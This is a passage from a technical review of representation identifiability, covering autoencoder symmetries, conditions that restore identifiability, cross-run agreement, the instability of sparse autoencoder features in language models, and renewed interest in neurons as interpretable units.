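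Training a model to classify constrains its representation even less, because the classifier can ignore part of it. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (2026) uses a representation with two parts, u and v, and a classifier that uses only u. Changing v altered how well the representation could be used to identify transformations of an image, such as flips or crops, but didn't change any of the classifier's predictions.

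### Linear autoencoders

The linear case shows how much of this freedom training can remove. Let the encoder be a matrix E and the decoder a matrix W, and subtract the mean from the data first. The loss is

Σₙ ‖WExₙ − xₙ‖²

In a linear autoencoder with encoder E and decoder W, replacing them with AE and WA⁻¹ leaves the loss unchanged for any invertible matrix A. Baldi and Hornik analysed this loss in 1989. At its minimum, the outputs span the same subspace as in principal component analysis, but the loss does not favour the principal axes over any other coordinates within that subspace.

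A common addition to the loss is an L2 penalty, also called weight decay, which is λ times the sum of the squared weights. When observations and codes are single numbers, the encoder multiplies by e and the decoder by w, so the reconstruction is exact whenever ew = 1. The pairs e = 10, w = 0.1 and e = w = 1 both reconstruct exactly, but their squared weights sum to 100.01 and 2, so the penalty favours the second. The penalty also shrinks the reconstructions. If the squared observations sum to 4 and λ is 1, the best weights are e = w = 0.866 (or both −0.866), and each reconstruction is 75% of its observation.

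With longer codes, the penalty still can't fix the axes, because rotating or reflecting the codes leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019) proved in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* that optimal solutions differ only by these rotations and reflections. Both preserve distances, so all optimal solutions agree on which codes are neighbours. A standard decomposition of the decoder matrix easily recovers the principal axes. Kunin and colleagues began their work after a 2018 paper by Plaut reported recovering the axes this way from a trained autoencoder, which is impossible in general without a penalty. They checked the source code and found that it did include a penalty.

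In *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually*, Bao, Lucas and colleagues (2020) gave each code number its own penalty, λ₁ < λ₂ < … < λₖ. The loss is then lowest when the least penalised number encodes the direction with the most variance, the second number encodes the direction with the next most, and so on. If the penalties are not too large and the variances all differ, the code is unique except for the sign of each number.

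The word "eventually" in their title refers to how slowly training gets there. Gradient descent soon finds the right subspace, but then has to rotate the codes into place along a narrow, nearly flat valley of the loss. The condition number, which is the ratio of the steepest curvature to the shallowest, measures how narrow the valley is, and the number of training steps grows roughly in proportion to it. Bao and colleagues proved that at the optimum it is at least

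2(k − 1)(σ₁² − σₖ²) Σᵢ (σᵢ² − σₖ²) / (σ₁²σₖ²)

where σᵢ² is the variance along the i-th principal axis and the sum runs from i = 2 to k − 1. If the variances are 10, 9, …, 1, the bound is 583. If they are 20, 19, …, 1, it is 6,173. These figures assume the best possible choice of penalties. In a test on artificial data with 1,000 dimensions, the method failed to get even moderately close to the axes within 50,000 passes through the data once the codes were long enough.

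Bao and colleagues sped up training by adding a small rotation to each update, which leaves the reconstructions unchanged. For a linear autoencoder, one can also compute the axes directly. But the slow convergence matters for other models, because training can stop far from a loss's essentially unique solution with almost no sign of this in the reconstruction error.

Without any penalty, the starting weights decide which coordinates training ends with. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, studied gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which keeps the matrix EEᵀ − WᵀW constant throughout training. In the single-number example, e² − w² never changes. If this difference starts at 3, training ends with e = 1.82 and w = 0.55 (or both negative). If it starts at 0, both weights end at 1 (or both at −1). With longer codes, different runs can stretch different axes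 by different amounts. More data doesn't help with this, but weight decay and very small starting weights do. Trained networks that didn't meet the theorem's assumptions contradicted several of its predictions, so the result may be of little use for understanding deep autoencoders.

### Why nonlinear codes are not identifiable

Statisticians call a quantity in a model identifiable if the distribution of the observations determines it. Two versions of the model that produce the same distribution must then agree on that quantity, perhaps up to harmless changes such as reordering. If a quantity isn't identifiable, no amount of data can settle its value.

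Specifying the distribution of the codes in advance doesn't make them unique. Variational autoencoders usually assume that codes follow a standard Gaussian distribution, whose density depends only on the distance from the origin. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) points out that rotating the codes leaves this distribution unchanged, so no test of the distribution can detect the rotation.

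Nonlinear changes can be equally hard to detect. Suppose that h rotates each two-number code about the origin by an angle, in radians, equal to its squared distance from the origin. Each code stays at the same distance from the origin, and no region changes in area, so the distribution is still a standard Gaussian. But (1, 0) moves to (0.54, 0.84) and (2, 0) moves to (−1.31, −1.51), so the distance between them grows from 1 to about 3. If the decoder undoes h, the observations have exactly the same distribution as before.

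*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (Mikulasch and Zenke, 2026) describes recovering independent causes from nonlinear mixtures as ill-defined without further constraints. When the mixture is linear and the causes are independent and not Gaussian, independent component analysis (ICA) can recover them up to order, sign and scale.

### Extra data and structure that restore identifiability

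One remedy is to record something else about each observation, such as when it was made. Suppose the codes have a standard Gaussian distribution in the morning, but their first number has twice the variance in the afternoon. The swirl leaves the morning's distribution unchanged but distorts the afternoon's, so one can detect it. Researchers have proved identifiability using this kind of variation, experiments that change one cause at a time, or several views of the same scene. The order of observations in time can also be enough. Mikulasch and Zenke prove that, under conditions they describe as mild, models that predict the next code from earlier ones can recover the true latent variables up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift).

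An affine map can still mix the variables. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a household robot that must slide a cup without disturbing a knife. If one code number mixes the positions of both, changing it to correct the cup's position could also move the knife. Their method separates such variables by assuming that no two of them affect exactly the same set of observed quantities. Suppose position affects pixels 1 and 2 while colour affects pixel 3, giving three dependencies. If each code number mixes position and colour equally, both numbers affect all three pixels, giving six. Choosing the rotation with the fewest dependencies recovers position and colour, up to order and sign, provided the dependencies don't cancel by coincidence.

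Restricting the decoder can make it identifiable without labels or time. Wu (2026), in *Beyond ICA*, considers decoders made of finitely many affine pieces, as ReLU networks are, and codes drawn from a mixture of Gaussians. Under conditions on the pieces and the mixture, the distribution of the observations determines the decoder up to an affine change of coordinates. This holds even if every observation has several codes, so the set of possible codes and their probabilities can be identifiable when no single code is. One condition is that each piece has an edge in the observation space that it doesn't share with any other piece. The decoder f(z) = |z|, for which the observation 2 has the codes 2 and −2, fails this condition because both its pieces have their only edge at 0.

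Exact identifiability may also be more than anyone needs. Cui and Xu (2026), in *Identifiability of Latent Variable Models with Flexible Latent Distributions*, study models of yes-or-no answers to p questions, such as an exam that measures several abilities. If the abilities can have any distribution, exact identifiability fails for almost every setting of the parameters. However, after setting aside rotations and similar changes, the remaining ambiguity is at most

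C exp(−c(log p)²)

for some positive constants C and c, which shrinks faster than any power of 1/p. This resembles the old result that the arbitrary part of a person's intelligence score vanishes as the number of tests grows. Their model is more restrictive than a neural decoder, because each answer depends on a single weighted sum of the abilities.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the truth

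Codes can be the same across several training runs and still be wrong. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish two properties in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*. A representation is statistically identifiable if all optimal runs agree up to a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if the learned codes also match the factors that produced the data. Both definitions allow an error of up to ε.

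Their main theorem is about statistical identifiability. It assumes that all optimal runs produce the same outputs, and that decoders change short distances by a factor of at most 1 + L in either direction. The codes from any two optimal runs then agree up to rotations, reflections and shifts, with an error of at most

ε = c√(2L + L²)Δ

where c and Δ don't depend on the model. To see why, consider decoding a code with the first run's decoder and finding the second run's code for the same output. If both decoders preserve short distances exactly, this round trip does too, so it can only be a rigid motion. If they nearly preserve distances, it is nearly rigid. But the bound loosens quickly. A distortion of only 1% already gives ε = 0.14cΔ, and 10% gives 0.46cΔ.

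Nelson and colleagues tested the theorem on pairs of small autoencoders for handwritten digits, using an activation function that let them control the distortion. Less distortion led to closer agreement, as predicted. They then compared larger models trained separately on the same data. For each type of coordinate change, the table gives the average distance between matching codes after the best change of that type, as a fraction of the diameter of the code space. The last column uses ICA, which aligns the codes without knowing which ones match.

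| Pair of models | Reordering | Rotation and rescaling | Any linear map | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, a language model | 0.219 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| Masked autoencoder | 0.197 | 0.109 | 0.036 | 0.145 |
| ResNet-18, an image classifier | 0.382 | 0.206 | 0.175 | 0.312 |

Two runs of a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in missing parts of its input, matched closely up to a linear map. Matching them with only a rotation left three times the error, so the runs had stretched the latent space differently. Nelson and colleagues call the linear agreement between the language models excellent, but its error was 13% of the diameter, which is sizeable. ICA achieved 25% to 59% of the improvement possible with a rotation fitted to matching codes.

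Structural identifiability requires assumptions about the world as well as the model. Nelson and colleagues prove that an autoencoder followed by ICA approximately recovers the true factors if four conditions hold:

- The factors are independent.
- They are not Gaussian.
- The process that turns them into observations nearly preserves distances.
- The autoencoder reconstructs perfectly.

A white square sliding across a black background satisfies the distance condition, because each small step changes the same number of pixels wherever the square is. Nobody can check this condition for most real data, since the true factors are unknown.

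On four image collections with known factors, adding ICA to an ordinary autoencoder raised the average modularity score from 0.39 to 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the best specialised method. Modularity measures how far each number in the code reflects only one factor. The improvement was smallest on the one collection of real photographs, which show a robot arm. The score there rose from 0.42 to 0.44, while a specialised method reached 0.51. Nelson and colleagues also used the known factors to choose the training settings, which isn't possible when the factors are unknown.

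They also tried ICA on OpenPhenom, a large masked autoencoder for microscope images of cells. A classifier had to detect whether researchers had altered a particular gene, using images from laboratory plates it had not seen in training. For all six genes, it did better with the ICA coordinates than with a random rotation of the same codes, by 0.023 to 0.043 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A rotation neither adds nor removes information, but it can still affect an analysis like this one, because the classifier used decision trees, which split the data on one code number at a time.

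### Distances along the decoder manifold

Some quantities are the same in all coordinates. Syrota and colleagues propose measuring these instead of trying to make the codes themselves identifiable.

Let J be the decoder's Jacobian at a code z. A small step dz in the latent space moves the output by J dz, whose squared length is

dzᵀ(JᵀJ)dz

The matrix JᵀJ, called the pullback metric, converts small steps in the latent space into distances on the decoder manifold, where J is the decoder's Jacobian. If we relabel the codes with h, whose Jacobian is H, a step dz becomes H dz and the decoder's Jacobian becomes JH⁻¹. Their product is still J dz, so the step's length is unchanged. The length of a path is the sum of the lengths of its steps, so it is unchanged too. So is the geodesic distance between two codes, which is the length of the shortest path between them along the manifold.

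For instance, suppose the decoder for A, B and C preserved lengths before the second axis was stretched tenfold, so its metric was the identity matrix. Stretching changes the metric to a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.01. Under the new metric, the distance from A to C is still √(0.01 × 10²) = 1, and C is again the nearest point to A.

When two codes tie for best, the geodesic distance between their outputs is also the same in any coordinates. For the parabola decoder and the observation (0, 1), that distance is 1.80 along the parabola. Geodesic distance can show how far apart the outputs of two tied codes are, but not which code is right.

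Syrota and colleagues prove that angles, areas and volumes on the manifold are also identifiable. Straight-line distances between codes are not, unless one allows only decoders whose manifolds have no intrinsic curvature. One can define the average of several points as the point on the manifold with the smallest mean squared geodesic distance to them, but more than one point may qualify. Two opposite points on a circle, for example, have two such averages, one on each side.

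The proofs assume that the decoder is injective, that its Jacobian has full rank, and that the models being compared share exactly the same manifold. Real training runs meet the last condition only approximately. To see whether the theory still helps, Syrota and colleagues trained 30 models from different random starting points on each of two data sets. They measured the distances between the same 100 pairs of test images in every model, then divided the standard deviation of each pair's distance across models by its mean.

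Geodesic distances varied less than straight-line distances in both experiments. One used three classes of handwritten digits and an injective decoder. The other used CelebA faces, codes of 64 numbers and a decoder that might not have been injective. The paper runs its statistical test in the wrong direction and treats a p-value of 1.00 as strong evidence. But the t-statistics of −8.64 and −22.33 are large enough in magnitude that the correct test would clearly support the same conclusion.

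Geodesic distances are much slower to compute, because each one requires a search for the shortest path. They also depend on how one measures distance between observations. With raw pixels, moving an object slightly can count as a larger change than replacing it with something else of similar brightness. And because the method doesn't choose axes, a scientist can't use it to find which code number represents, say, the age of a cell.

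### Agreement between separately trained models

Separately trained networks often have much in common, even though the reconstruction loss doesn't require inputs that are close together in one network's code to be close together in another's. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that models converge on the same representation of the world as they become more capable, even if some learn from images and others from text.

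In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that common similarity scores exaggerate this convergence. Representations with many dimensions can score as similar even when they are unrelated. Taking the best match over all pairs of layers, as many studies do, also inflates the scores of deeper models. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the data so that images no longer matched their captions, recomputed the score each time, and counted only similarity above the 95th percentile of the shuffled scores.

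Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the distances in two representations. The correction reduced its correlation with the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. A second score counts how many of each item's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, and its correlation with the language model's ability stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on how far apart the items are.

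Shi and colleagues dispute part of this. They show that correcting the best score over all layers can itself reverse a trend. For the LLaMA-1 language models, this correction changed a correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When they compared layers chosen in advance, the trend kept its sign, so they regard convergence in distances as an open question.

They also explain how models could have the same neighbours but different distances. In a simplified setting, they prove that two common training objectives lead to squared distances of D and 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is a constant called the temperature. The second formula always increases with D, so both models rank distances in the same order. But with t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 in the first model become 1.26 and 1.73 in the second.

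Similarity between models isn't always evidence that they have learned the same thing. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models, compared with 0.612 between trained ones. Shared architecture therefore accounts for a large part of the similarity. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what representations are converging to.

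*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) finds the direction in a network's activations that most promotes each word in a language model and each class in an image classifier. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately maps one model's directions onto the other's. It also works for words not used in the fitting, even though the image classifier was never trained on text. This is far more agreement than we would expect if each model's coordinates were arbitrary.

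The two models still have to be aligned by the rotation before their numbers can be compared directly. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) makes the same point about published models, whose weights use one of many equivalent coordinate systems. Agreement between whole representations also does not guarantee that their parts match, since sparse autoencoders trained on the same activations often find different features.

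## Whether sparse features in language models are unique

A language model represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector called an activation, which it updates layer by layer. In GPT-2 Small, for example, an activation has 768 numbers. A sparse autoencoder describes the activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may contain tens of thousands. Here the activation is the observation, and its code has one number for each direction in the dictionary, with almost all of them zero.

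For an activation h, the encoder and decoder compute

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is a direction of length one. A feature consists of one such direction and its strength, which is the corresponding number in z. The function σ ensures that no strength is negative and that most are zero. In the older design, σ is ReLU and the training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the strengths. The newer TopK design keeps the k largest strengths for each activation.

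Researchers turned to these features because single neurons seemed hard to interpret. Anthropic (2023) gave the example of an image classifier neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't quite perpendicular. This works if only a few concepts are present at a time, and a sparse autoencoder seems well suited to separating them. When researchers look at the passages where a feature is strongest, they often find a common theme, such as percentage signs or adverbs of frequency.

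Some people hoped to use sparse features to list every concept in a model. Paulo and Belrose note that such a list might let people check safety properties, for example that a model will never lie, but they point out that this seems to require a single correct list. There could be no such list if an activation has several equally good codes in the same dictionary, or if there are several equally good dictionaries.

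### Two codes from one dictionary

The decoder is linear, so it guarantees a unique best code only if none of its columns is a linear combination of the others. A dictionary with more directions than dimensions can't meet this condition, so uniqueness has to come from sparsity.

Sparsity isn't always enough. Take activations of three numbers and a dictionary with four directions:

- v₁ = (1, 0, 1)/√2
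- v₂ = (−1, 0, 1)/√2
- v₃ = (0, 1, 1)/√2
- v₄ = (0, −1, 1)/√2

v₁ + v₂ and v₃ + v₄ both equal (0, 0, √2), so (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) are both codes for this activation. Each code uses two features, has strengths that add up to 2, and reproduces the activation exactly. If the four features stood for four concepts, the two codes would give interpretations that share no concepts.

The outputs that use at most two features form six flat wedges, one for each pair. The wedge for v₁ and v₂ crosses the wedge for v₃ and v₄ along the vertical axis, so every point on the axis above zero has two codes, one from each pair. A curved decoder can have the same kind of self-crossing.

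Activations exactly on the axis are rare, but those near it have two codes that fit almost equally well. For (0.02, 0, √2), features 1 and 2 still give an exact code, while features 3 and 4 leave an error of 0.02, about 1.4% of the activation's length. Real sparse autoencoders make much larger errors. One that explains 89% of the variance leaves errors about a third as large as the activations' typical distance from their mean, so a difference of 1.4% would hardly matter.

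Donoho and Elad proved in 2003 that an activation's sparsest exact code is unique if it uses few enough directions. A set of directions is linearly dependent if one of them is a linear combination of the others. Let m be the size of the smallest linearly dependent set in the dictionary. If a code reproduces an activation exactly with fewer than m/2 directions, every other exact code for that activation uses more directions.

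To prove this, suppose a second code reproduced the same activation with no more directions than the first. Subtracting one code from the other would give a combination of fewer than m directions that adds up to zero. Those directions would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible because every linearly dependent set has at least m directions.

In the example, any three of the four directions are linearly independent, but all four together are dependent, so m is 4. The theorem therefore covers only codes with one feature, and the tie occurs between codes with two features.

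GPT-2 Small's activations have 768 dimensions, so any 769 directions are linearly dependent, and the theorem can cover codes with at most 384 features. A dictionary of random directions would almost surely reach this limit, which is well above the few dozen features in a typical code. But learned directions aren't random, and if just three of them lie in one plane, m is at most 3 and the guarantee covers only codes with a single feature. The theorem also requires exact reproduction, which sparse autoencoders don't achieve.

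### What a one-pass encoder misses

A unique sparsest code is only useful if the encoder finds it. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as an amortised approximation to sparse coding, an older method that solves an optimisation problem for each activation. As with ordinary autoencoders, replacing this optimisation with a single pass through an encoder leaves an amortisation gap between the encoder's code and the optimal one.

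The four directions show where the gap comes from. Suppose a ReLU encoder must be exact, at any strengths, for activations that contain one feature or a mixture of one from each pair (1 or 2 with 3 or 4). Only one encoder meets this requirement. For an activation (a, b, c), it computes

z₁ = ReLU(√2a), z₂ = ReLU(−√2a), z₃ = ReLU(√2b), z₄ = ReLU(−√2b)

The activation 2v₁ + v₂ has only one code with two features, which is 2 for feature 1 and 1 for feature 2. The encoder returns 1 for feature 1 and nothing else, which leaves an error of 1.41. At the tied activation (0, 0, √2), it returns no features. The encoder computes one weighted sum per feature, and no choice of weights works for every pair of features.

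*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proved a general version of this. If there are more features than dimensions, and two or more features can be active at once in any combination, an encoder of this form always has a gap, even when the activation contains enough information to recover the code.

They then measured the gap on artificial data with 16 true features, three active at a time, and activations of eight numbers. They scored each method by matching learned features with true ones and averaging the correlations between their strengths, with 1 as a perfect score. When they supplied the true dictionary, an encoder with an extra hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher than the standard one, and optimising the code separately for each activation scored higher still. When each method also had to learn the dictionary,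 sparse coding scored more than 10% higher than all the others. The gap grew in a larger test with 1,000 features, 20 of them active, and activations of 200 numbers.

For language models the evidence is less direct, because nobody knows the true codes. O'Neill and colleagues trained dictionaries of 16,896 features on activations from GPT-2 Small. The standard encoder used an average of 35.7 features per activation, with a relative squared error of 0.061. The encoder with a hidden layer was both sparser and more accurate, with 31.1 features and an error of 0.055, but it had learned its own dictionary, which may explain part of the improvement. Its features were also easier to describe. When a language model used short descriptions to predict where features would be active, the median score was 0.83 for this encoder and about 0.6 for the standard one. O'Neill and colleagues did not test TopK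 encoders.

### Dictionaries from different seeds

Two dictionaries can differ harmlessly in the order and scale of their features. The order is arbitrary, and setting the length of every direction to one removes the choice of scale.

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK autoencoders with 32,768 features each on Pythia-160M, a small language model. The two training runs used the same eight billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. They then paired each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other to maximize the average cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). They did this once with the decoder directions and once with the encoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

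By this rule, 42% of the features were shared. The 30% figure for Llama 3 8B came from a dictionary with about 131,000 features. The similarity threshold of 0.7 is moderate. It allows an angle of up to 46 degrees, but two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.04.

Comparing more runs matched more features, but only slowly. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one still had no match in the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while increasing the dictionary size or the number of active features reduced it. Many of the unmatched features seemed meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well, but the feature paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10.

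Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, 64 of them active at a time. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that feature's own. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of them. This is much more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the dictionaries were smaller, the model was different, and the encoder directions didn't have to match.

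The type of autoencoder also makes a large difference, as their results for one layer of GPT-2 show.

| Type | Active features | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

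JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. With 93 active features, it explained as much variance as TopK did with 80 and had a third as many unstable features. The ReLU autoencoder had almost no unstable features but explained less variance.

### Why the seeds disagree

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between training runs to the training loss, which has many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different solutions. Running the training many times and keeping the dictionary with the lowest loss could get around the local optima, but several dictionaries may share that lowest loss.

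Suppose that part of the activation varies equally in all directions within a plane. One run learns three directions in the plane at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another learns 60°, 180° and 300°. Either set can reproduce any point in the plane exactly with at most two active features, so neither is sparser than the other. But directions from different sets are at least 60° apart, which makes their cosine similarity at most 0.5. The comparison would therefore find no shared features, even though both sets span the same plane.

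Gerasimov and colleagues found signs in GPT-2 that some features vary between training runs because they share a low-dimensional subspace. These unstable features occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and they occupied nearly the same subspace in each run. As a check, the researchers built artificial data with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane, where the dictionary isn't identifiable. The 80 reappeared in nearly every run, while the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Training on ten billion tokens instead of one billion reduced the instability in GPT-2, but the unstable share levelled off at about 8%. The researchers caution that some features may be unstable for other reasons.

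The unstable features were also active less often, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44% for the stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues allowed for this by removing four unstable features for every stable one, but removing the unstable features still had far less effect on the reconstruction and on GPT-2's predictions. Descriptions of unstable features mostly concerned word fragments, capital letters and punctuation, while stable features more often corresponded to phrases, grammatical roles or groups of related meanings.

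### Dictionaries of different sizes

The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on the size of its dictionary, which the person training it has to choose. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 (43%) had no counterpart in the smallest one, meaning no feature there had a decoder similarity of 0.7 or more to them.

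One feature in the larger dictionary that had no close counterpart in the smaller one responded to the phrase "make sure". The nearest features in the smaller dictionary had similarities to it of about 0.3, and the smaller autoencoder made unusually large errors wherever the phrase occurred. When Leask and colleagues inserted such features into the smaller autoencoder, its reconstructions generally improved, which shows that small dictionaries omit some information altogether. Inserting a feature that did have a counterpart usually made reconstructions worse, because the autoencoder then counted the same information twice.

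Training a very large dictionary to solve this problem creates another. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, one for each colour and shape, and use two of them to describe a blue square. A larger dictionary might have nine features, one for each combination, and describe the blue square with a single feature. The larger dictionary has a lower training loss because its code is sparser, although the model may well represent colour and shape separately.

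To see whether this happens in practice, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions in one of their larger dictionaries. This represented each direction using about four of 2,304 more basic ones. A feature for Albert Einstein, for instance, broke down into directions related to scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given only the descriptions of the basic directions, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. The basic directions also resembled the features of smaller dictionaries trained directly on GPT-2. But they explained only 55% of the variance in the larger dictionary, so its features are not just combinations of simpler ones.

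Leask and colleagues recommend trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes and choosing the one that works best for the task. This is sensible for someone who wants a tool, but it means abandoning the idea of a single correct list of features.

### Making dictionaries agree

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should measure consistency routinely and that low consistency is not inevitable. Their measure pairs the features of two dictionaries and averages the similarities of the pairs. With suitable design choices, TopK autoencoders trained on a language model scored 0.80. This score is an average similarity rather than a share of matching features, so it contradicts Paulo and Belrose less directly than it seems to. For example, the average would be 0.80 if three quarters of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.2. Song and colleagues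 also found that more consistent features had more similar descriptions, which suggests that the score reflects something about meaning.

Constraining the dictionary can also make it more stable. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) requires every direction to be a weighted average of activations from real data, with no negative weights. In vision models, small changes to the training data could change an ordinary dictionary considerably, and the constraint reduced this instability. Older dictionary learning methods were also more stable than sparse autoencoders but reconstructed the data less well.

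Gerasimov and colleagues instead pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and used the features that reappeared most often to initialize a new autoencoder. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one and had far fewer unstable features. The drawback is having to train several autoencoders to get one.

Dictionaries, like codes, can agree across runs and still be wrong. In the example of the plane, a rule that always put one direction at 0° would make every run agree, but the choice of 0° would be just as arbitrary as any other angle.

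### Claims about a single feature

How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what a researcher concludes from a feature, such as one that seems to represent deception.

The safest claim about a sparse feature is that its direction influences what the model writes. A researcher can test this by removing the direction from the model's activations or adding it, then checking how the output changes. The result holds for that direction even if no other training run would have found it.

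Claiming that the feature is *the* model's concept of deception is riskier. A different seed might divide the same region of activation space differently, and a larger dictionary might split the feature into several kinds of deception or merge it with something else. A convincing description doesn't help much here. Gerasimov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, and some features still got high scores for their descriptions. Very few were stable when the autoencoder was retrained, a problem that the description scores had not revealed.

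The riskiest claim is that an inactive deception feature shows the model isn't being deceptive. The dictionary may have no feature for the kind of deception in question, just as the smallest GPT-2 dictionary had none for "make sure". The encoder may miss a feature that belongs in the best code. Or the activation may have two good codes, only one of which includes the feature. In the four-direction example, you can't tell from the code (0, 0, 1, 1) that features 1 and 2 would have described the activation equally well.

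*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends reporting how stable features are across seeds and checking their effects by intervention. It also advises researchers to present a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the model rather than as its true features.

### Going back to neurons

Late in 2026, several researchers argued that the field had abandoned neurons too early. A neuron here is a hidden unit in one of the model's feedforward layers, and its activation is a single number. Researchers can find neurons without training a second model.

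Neurons also lack the ambiguity of coordinates, because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately. For two neurons with inputs 1 and −1, ReLU gives (1, 0), and rotating that result by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the inputs first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. The results differ, so mixing neurons generally changes what the network computes. One can only reorder them and, in some designs, rescale them. Each neuron therefore has one activation for a given network and input, without anyone having to choose a dictionary or search for a code.

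Being unique doesn't make neurons understandable, and in 2023 they seemed not to be. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls a project from that year that could interpret only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons by its most generous measure. Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has changed position and estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main function, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained.

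Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to mix unrelated concepts started by detecting one of them and expanded from there. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think the combination arbitrary. Cammarata describes the essay as a working hypothesis and its audits as preliminary, and acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job.

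Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, give more systematic evidence from a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Most of its neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others. A second language model, given only a neuron's description, was 95% accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron apart from random text. This test is fairly easy because random text seldom resembles what a neuron responds to. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts.

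*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines both what activates neurons and what they contribute to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Although these inputs have little in common, the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or less of the sampled cases. This finding is narrower than Cammarata's, because a neuron could still contribute unrelated concepts in different contexts.

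Neurons also seem useful in practice. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used them to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

The main drawback is the number of neurons involved. Tigges and colleagues reported that their model's loss rose by only 2.9% when they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons they tested for each token and set the rest to zero. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply on the forum LessWrong, measured how many neurons 23 models needed for the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5%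 in the largest, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 per token. A sparse autoencoder typically uses a few dozen features per token, though only for one layer. Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, an explanation with hundreds of thousands of parts is hard to read, and researchers would have to choose which neurons to mention.

The neurons are also fixed only for one trained network, and the argument doesn't guarantee that retraining the same language model from a different seed will produce the same ones. This hardly matters to someone auditing a particular model, but it does matter to someone who wants a list of concepts that applies to language models in general.
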